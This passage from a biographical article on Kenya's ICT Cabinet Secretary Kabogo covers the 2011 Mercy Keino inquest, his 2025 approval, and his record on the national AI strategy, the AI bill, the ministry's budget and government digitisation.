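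Mercy Keino, a University of Nairobi student, died on the night of 17–18 June 2011 (Nation's *Ghosts of politics past* (2025) misdates her death to June 2021). She had been at a party in an apartment building in Westlands, and her body lay on Waiyaki Way, a busy road. Press reports describe Kabogo as the host. He told MPs in 2025 that he had not invited people to a party and was in the wrong place at the wrong time.

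Police could not establish how Keino died or who was responsible, so the Director of Public Prosecutions, Keriako Tobiko, ordered an inquest. Magistrate Peter Ndwiga heard 46 witnesses and ruled on 7 October 2016 that Kabogo and five other people had no motive to harm her and could not be held liable for her death. He found that the evidence did not show they had committed an offence.

The most damaging testimony had come from a witness who said Kabogo "slapped, kicked and trampled on the deceased". The Star (2016) reported that Ndwiga found this false and said the CCTV footage did not support it. This was much better for Kabogo than a ruling that the evidence was insufficient.

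Ndwiga was much less certain about how Keino had died. He said it was unclear, but inferred from circumstantial evidence that she had walked onto the road while drunk and that a hit-and-run driver had struck her. The pathologist who examined her body could not determine the cause of death, or whether a vehicle had hit her there or someone had killed her elsewhere, according to Nairobi News' *Governor Kabogo cleared in Mercy Keino murder inquest*.

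Her parents rejected the ruling and held Kabogo morally responsible because they believed he should have made sure his guests got home safely. Tobiko said the proceedings had raised more questions than answers and asked for the file to see whether the case could go further. In 2025 Tobiko's former office was among the agencies that supplied references and background checks on the nominees, and the committee recommended all three.

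Kabogo expressed sympathy for Keino's family at the hearing and told MPs, "I was acquitted by an inquest." But an inquest is a magistrate's inquiry into how a person died, and it cannot acquit anyone. "In an inquest, there is no accused person," the criminal lawyer Richard Onsongo explains in Nation's *Public inquests are outdated and are no longer roads to justice*. If an inquest points to a suspect, prosecutors must bring a separate case in which the witnesses testify again.

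Kabogo also said he hoped "the driver of the truck that killed her" would own up, which is more definite than Ndwiga's finding. He could more safely have said that the magistrate found no evidence of an offence by him.

### Approval and oath

The committee tabled its report, the National Assembly of Kenya's *Fourth Report Of The Committee On Appointments* (2025), on the morning of 16 January. MPs debated it that afternoon, so those outside the committee had only a few hours to read its 64 pages. The committee found that Kabogo "demonstrated knowledge of topical, administrative and technical issues" relevant to the ministry. It used much the same sentence for the other two nominees, so the finding is weak evidence about Kabogo himself.

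Ichung'wa, once a fierce critic of Kabogo, moved the motion to approve the three nominees. He ranked Kabogo first among Kiambu's governors and said their earlier run-ins had been "nothing personal". Junet objected that Ichung'wa was ignoring the sitting governor, Kimani Wamatangi, then seconded the motion.

Two MPs supported him with more concrete examples. Irene Mayaka recalled visiting Kiambu as a county assembly member to learn from its cashless revenue system. Ann Wamuratha, who represents Kiambu County, said she had found free Wi-Fi in a maternity hospital when Kabogo was governor, but that it was no longer available. These examples are weak evidence of how well he would run a national ministry, but they suggest that his digital work was visible outside his own office.

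The debate lasted about an hour and covered all three nominees. James Nyikal thought Kabogo had dealt well with the questions about Keino, but said integrity was still the country's biggest problem. Martin Owino wanted future vetting to draw on regular performance reports from ministries, because MPs were relying on one another's praise. Kisia (2025) reported in *MPs approve Ruto's CS nominees* that nobody opposed the motion and MPs approved it by acclamation. The Standard said in its headline that MPs had lived up to their "laundry tag", a jibe that parliament cleans up the President's nominees.

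Kabogo took the oath at State House on 17 January. According to State House Kenya's *Kabogo, Kinyanjui, and Kagwe Take Oath of Office* (2025), Ruto told him to deliver 100,000 km of fibre-optic cable and said it would create millions of jobs. Ruto also spoke of digital hubs in all 1,450 wards, the areas that elect county assembly members. A day earlier, Owino had told the House that three hubs in his constituency still had no equipment despite his many letters.

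### The ministry Kabogo took over

The ministry has two state departments, one for ICT and the digital economy and the other for broadcasting and telecommunications. Each has a principal secretary, its top civil servant, who runs it and answers for its spending. The Cabinet Secretary sets policy, takes bills to the cabinet and makes regulations under the ICT laws.

Several state bodies do much of the ministry's work. The ICT Authority looks after government networks and systems, and a separate authority develops Konza. The ministry is also responsible for the Kenya Broadcasting Corporation, the state broadcaster. In 2025 Ruto nominated Stephen Isaboke to run the broadcasting department. Isaboke promised a turnaround plan for the broadcaster and for Telkom, a telephone company, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *PS Nominee Stephen Isaboke Unveils Plans to Ensure Media Freedom*.

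Money was tight across the government. President Ruto warned the new ministers about austerity and said many people would have to "make do with less than expected" (Ruto, 2025, *Remarks by His Excellency William Samoei Ruto*).

Kabogo had less power over online speech than his answers at the hearing implied. The Kenya Information and Communications Act of 1998 makes the Communications Authority, which is legally independent of the government, responsible for licensing telecoms, broadcasting and postal services. A minister can give the authority general policy guidelines but cannot decide its individual cases. The constitution also requires broadcast licensing to be free of government and political control. The Data Protection Commissioner enforces privacy law, the Media Council handles complaints about journalists, and the police and prosecutors deal with offences under the cybercrimes act.

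Kenya had no dedicated AI law or regulator when Kabogo took office. The ICT ministry led on national AI policy and was preparing a national strategy, but powers over AI were spread across the government. For instance, the Data Protection Commissioner could act if an AI system misused personal data, and other ministries decided how to use AI in their own fields. Kagwe had told the committee that he wanted to use AI to help farmers with weather and crop production. Ruto's prepared speech at the swearing-in mentioned fibre and digital hubs but not AI.

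## In office: AI policy and public statements, January 2025–December 2026

Kabogo launched Kenya's first national AI strategy on 27 March 2025, about ten weeks after he took office. The strategy aims to make Kenya a regional leader in AI research and a net exporter of AI products. It has no legal force, as the law firm Covington noted in Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030*, but it points towards later legislation.

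### What the strategy contains

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) has three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Four "enablers" support them: governance, training, investment, and ethics and inclusion.

The infrastructure plans are the most ambitious. Within five years, Kenya is to build three data centres suitable for AI and a national factory for AI chips. The factory looks out of reach, because plants for advanced chips usually cost more than $10 billion each and the whole strategy would cost about $1.2 billion. Kimani (2025), in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*, put that total at no less than Sh152 billion by 2030, half of it for infrastructure.

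Under the data pillar, the government would tighten the rules on keeping Kenyans' data in the country and set up labs where developers can use clean local datasets. It would also change its purchasing rules to favour AI products made in Kenya. The first uses it has in mind are fairly modest, such as a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy in local languages and audio advice for farmers.

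The strategy's governance plan starts with a national AI policy, safety standards and audits to check that developers meet them. It relies on "soft" regulation at first, including sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. An AI act would follow only "as AI matures in Kenya". Public bodies would have to assess the ethical impact of their AI systems, and citizens would get a way to complain about them.

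The strategy also includes a national AI risk and safety institute, which, unlike the data centres and the chip factory, has no deadline. The government plans to measure its safety work by the number of standards and regulations it adopts, which would be a poor measure of whether AI systems in Kenya were safe. A separate target, fewer reported incidents of harmful AI behaviour, measures safety more directly. But a new complaints system would probably increase reports at first, even if harmful behaviour had not become more common.

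### Who wrote it

Kabogo probably had little influence on the strategy's content. Work on it began in April 2024, nine months before he joined the cabinet, according to CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*. CIPIT is a technology law centre at Strathmore University, and its staff helped draft the strategy.

The ministry first held three large workshops, where participants elected a smaller working group. The group included members from the ministry, the defence ministry, the phone company Safaricom, Microsoft, law firms, research centres and GIZ, Germany's development agency. Timothy Waema, a professor at the University of Nairobi, was the lead consultant. The team also interviewed officials, ran an online survey and held town hall meetings around the country. The European Union and the German government paid for the work, and GIZ gave technical advice throughout, according to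 BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse* (2025).

Kabogo signed the strategy's foreword, but in the acknowledgements John Tanui, the principal secretary for ICT, thanks the Cabinet Secretary for "her support". Tanui very likely wrote that page under Kabogo's predecessor, Margaret Ndung'u, and nobody updated it. Kabogo's main contribution was getting the strategy launched and arguing for it publicly.

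Muchiri (2025), in *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*, praised the public consultation on the strategy but argued that the document treats local communities as sources of data, testers and passive consumers. She also objected that it covers intellectual property but leaves out customary law, under which communities govern shared knowledge. In her example, exclusive rights over a compilation of African languages had held back further research on those languages.

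The strategy does include "participation and co-creation" among its guiding principles. Melissa Omino, CIPIT's director, said the consultation had grounded it in "a holistic Kenyan perspective", though she was also one of the strategy's technical experts. But Muchiri's point about roles still seems right, because the executive summary assigns innovation to companies and research to universities, while communities are to make sure the results are relevant to them.

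### Kabogo's views on AI

Kabogo's main theme is that Kenya should make AI as well as use it. "Kenya will not be just a consumer of AI," he said at the strategy's launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *CS Kabogo Unveils AI Strategy 2025-2030 to Lead Kenya's Digital Revolution* (2025). He called AI "an imperative" and said Kenyans would be "active architects of our digital future". He made the same argument in July 2026, when he said every technological revolution offers a choice between adopting innovation and shaping it.

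Kenya is a long way from this goal. Most of its AI research money comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). The strategy acknowledges that a few foreign suppliers dominate the AI chip market, and that export controls or high prices could cut off Kenya's access to chips.

Michael Michie, a technology executive who served on the working group, thinks the biggest gaps are in computing power, cloud capacity and the use of AI in public services. In The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, he suggested that the $1 billion fund for African AI projects announced by the United Arab Emirates in November 2025 could help close them. But he wanted Kenya to insist on local skills and infrastructure, local control "where needed" and benefits for the wider economy.

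This is difficult because Kenya needs foreign money and computing power to build its own industry, and stricter rules on where companies keep data could make it less attractive to investors. Covington's lawyers were already warning multinationals about possible pressure to store data locally. Kabogo has talked about control in broad terms, describing Kenya as the architect of its "digital destiny". The specific proposals on data come from the strategy.

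Kabogo is optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. He said it would automate some work but also create "new job spaces", and that it was "not here to replace us but to enhance our potential". To deal with the disruption, he proposed training and suggested bringing university students who have studied AI into the public service. The strategy, by contrast, describes job losses as a major concern for Kenyans, particularly in farming, manufacturing and services, at a time when many young people are already out of work. Kabogo gave no estimate of how many jobs Kenya might gain or lose, so it is hard to tell how well founded his optimism is.

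He also said Kenya had to balance AI's potential against the risk of malicious use, and that ethical principles should guide AI adoption. The strategy gives automated cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance as examples of misuse. In the press and ministry reports of the March 2025 launch and the July 2026 consultation, Kabogo talked about growth, jobs, misuse, ethics and rights, but not about whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems. The strategy proposes a programme of AI diplomacy and work with other countries to align standards, but does not make either a condition for deploying AI in Kenya.

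According to the ICT ministry's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*, Kabogo named "Data and AI Governance" as one of the strategy's three pillars. In the strategy itself, that pillar covers only data, and governance is an enabler. The difference matters little in practice, but a promise he made at the same event departed much further from the strategy.

### From strategy to rules

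At the launch, Kabogo promised to send Parliament an AI bill within four months, which meant by late July 2025. He said it would provide a framework for regulation and funding. The strategy he was launching, however, put legislation last, after a policy and a period of soft regulation.

The International Science Council found that Kenya still had no dedicated AI law in February 2026 and was relying on the Data Protection Act of 2019. That act is poorly suited to many AI problems, such as unsafe systems that use no personal data.

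The ministry opened the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy 2026 for public comment in July 2026, sixteen months after the strategy's launch. The strategy had called for a national policy, and a committee from inside and outside government prepared the draft. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a reprint of a Capital FM report, the policy would create a national framework for developing, deploying, using and governing AI. Its aims include more innovation, better infrastructure and skills, and greater "strategic autonomy", meaning less dependence on others.

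Kabogo invited everyone from researchers to students to respond, and said their ideas would shape how Kenya "governs AI, fosters innovation, protects fundamental rights" and develops talent. The deadline was 4 August, a week after Capital FM's report of 28 July. That left the public very little time to hear about a technical policy, read it and comment on the official template. The ministry said it would use the responses to refine the draft before finalising it.

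An AI bill had also appeared by then, about a year later than Kabogo had promised. In *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, Ngugi (2026) called the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 the centrepiece of the legislative effort. The bill would create an AI Commissioner, with an independent office to assess risks, develop policy and teach the public about AI. An advisory committee of officials, data protection authorities, scientists, companies and civil society groups would watch for new risks and consider the effects on jobs.

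The bill goes well beyond soft regulation. It could also reduce the ministry's influence, since the commissioner would take over developing AI policy. The commissioner's risk assessments would overlap with the work of the planned safety institute. Kenya could sensibly combine the two, especially since it has struggled to fund its existing strategy.

### Paying for the strategy

In November 2026, twenty months after the launch, the government had no dedicated AI budget, according to Kihaki in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*. Earlier that year, The Standard had described the Sh152 billion as a financing challenge the government had not fully resolved.

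Spread evenly over five years, the strategy would cost about Sh30 billion a year. The Treasury gave the whole digital economy and creative sector Sh8.6 billion for 2026/27, down from Sh12.7 billion the year before, according to TechTrends' *Digital Priorities Survive as Kenya Cuts ICT Spending* (2026). Even if the government spent that entire allocation on AI, it would cover less than a third of the strategy's annual cost.

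| | 2025/26 | 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the sector | Sh12.7 billion | Sh8.6 billion |
| World Bank-backed digital economy project | Sh3.7 billion | Sh4.3 billion |
| Everything else | Sh9.0 billion | Sh4.3 billion |

The World Bank-backed project pays for broadband, digital skills and putting public services online. Its share rose while the money for everything else fell by more than half, assuming the two years' totals cover the same programmes.

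Kenya may still be spending money on the strategy without an AI budget. The infrastructure pillar includes broadband, for instance, and the strategy relies on private investors as well as the state. It also proposes an AI innovation fund, financed from the national research budget. At the launch, Kabogo said the government was making significant investments in infrastructure and AI education. But without a separate budget line, Parliament and others cannot easily check how much of the Sh152 billion the government has found.

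The bill's delay also matters here because Kabogo had said the bill would settle how Kenya funds AI. Kenya's entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), lists an evaluation as planned but not yet done.

### How digital is the government?

Five days after taking office, Kabogo said he wanted the government fully digitised by the time he left, according to The Star's *CS Kabogo calls for full digitisation of state operations* (2025). He gave his own ministry 90 days to stop using paper for letters and memos. He argued that digital records would deter corruption because the Controller of Budget and the Auditor-General could see information from national and county governments in real time. He had made a similar argument for the revenue system in Kiambu.

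In mid-2026, Kabogo told a Senate committee that only 12% of some 6,000 national and county services were fully digital, Wanjala reported. Another 30% were partly digital, and 58% were mainly manual. On average, users completed only 37% of the transactions they started online. Government bodies held about 635 million paper records and had digitised less than a tenth of them.

These figures are unflattering to the government, which makes them more credible. They are hard to reconcile with other counts, most of which cover eCitizen, the website where Kenyans apply and pay for public services. Kabogo told the committee that the government had put 22,000 services on eCitizen. The Controller of Budget, Margaret Nyakang'o, counted 1,695 and called the result "dismal", according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Only 1,695 government services out of 11,000 migrated to eCitizen platform* (2026). Mzalendo's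 *Digitization and Automation of Government Services*, a page that tracks the government's promises, has the highest number.

| Source | Date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Kabogo | mid-2026 | 12% of about 6,000 services fully digital (roughly 720) |
| Kabogo | mid-2026 | 22,000 services on eCitizen |
| Controller of Budget | 31 March 2026 | 1,695 services on eCitizen, against an annual target of 11,000 |
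| Mzalendo | February 2026 | over 23,000 digitised services, about 85% of those targeted |

The government cannot have put 22,000 services online if it has only 6,000, so the counts must use different definitions. The larger counts may treat each form, fee or type of licence as a separate service. A service can be on eCitizen without being fully digital, if people pay online but still must visit an office. The Controller of Budget's figure may cover only services added during the financial year, since she compared it with an annual target, though her wording suggests a running total. Kabogo's 12% is the most useful figure for an ordinary user because it measures whether a person can complete the whole process online.

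He also told the senators that digitisation had raised average daily revenue from Sh50 million to Sh600 million. Much of the increase is probably money that public bodies were already collecting elsewhere, because a 2023 executive order required them to move their payments from older systems to a single eCitizen account. Kabogo's figures are more convincing as evidence that the state can now trace more of its income than as evidence of a twelvefold improvement in collection.

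Senator Godfrey Osotsi attacked the management of eCitizen in August 2025, after the Auditor-General reported irregularities. He accused Kabogo and senior technology officials of lacking the expertise to lead Kenya's digital transformation, according to K24 Digital's *Osotsi slams Kabogo after damning eCitizen audit* (2025). He also asked how the government could let a private institution run a system that served the whole country.

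At the 2026 committee hearing, Kabogo said private vendors had built and managed eCitizen, and that the government began moving it to the ICT Authority in 2022/23. He therefore inherited the problem, but it persisted. The Eastleigh Voice reported in 2026 that the government owned the platform but still paid three companies to maintain and operate it, including one that processed the revenue.

### Online speech and the 2027 election

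At his vetting, Kabogo said the existing cybercrimes act was adequate in principle, but the government amended it in 2025. In early July 2026, Techweez reported that the High Court had struck down a law allowing the government to block websites without a court order. The ruling was a setback for the government's tougher approach to online content, for which Kabogo was not solely responsible.

Much of the public argument for stronger controls has also come from the interior ministry. Its principal secretary for internal security, Raymond Omollo, told a conference in 2026 that cyberattacks on government institutions had increased and were costing the country billions of shillings a year. He said the approaching election had raised the risk of people using AI to manipulate public opinion. Ngugi noted that critics feared the government could use some of its new tools against the public.

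Kabogo's answers to the Senate committee on security were mostly about institutions. He said his ministry was responsible for developing and managing national cybersecurity infrastructure, working closely with security and law enforcement agencies. That shared role makes him harder to judge on security than on the AI bill, where he set the deadline himself.

Kabogo was still Cabinet Secretary in December 2026, with the general election eight months away.
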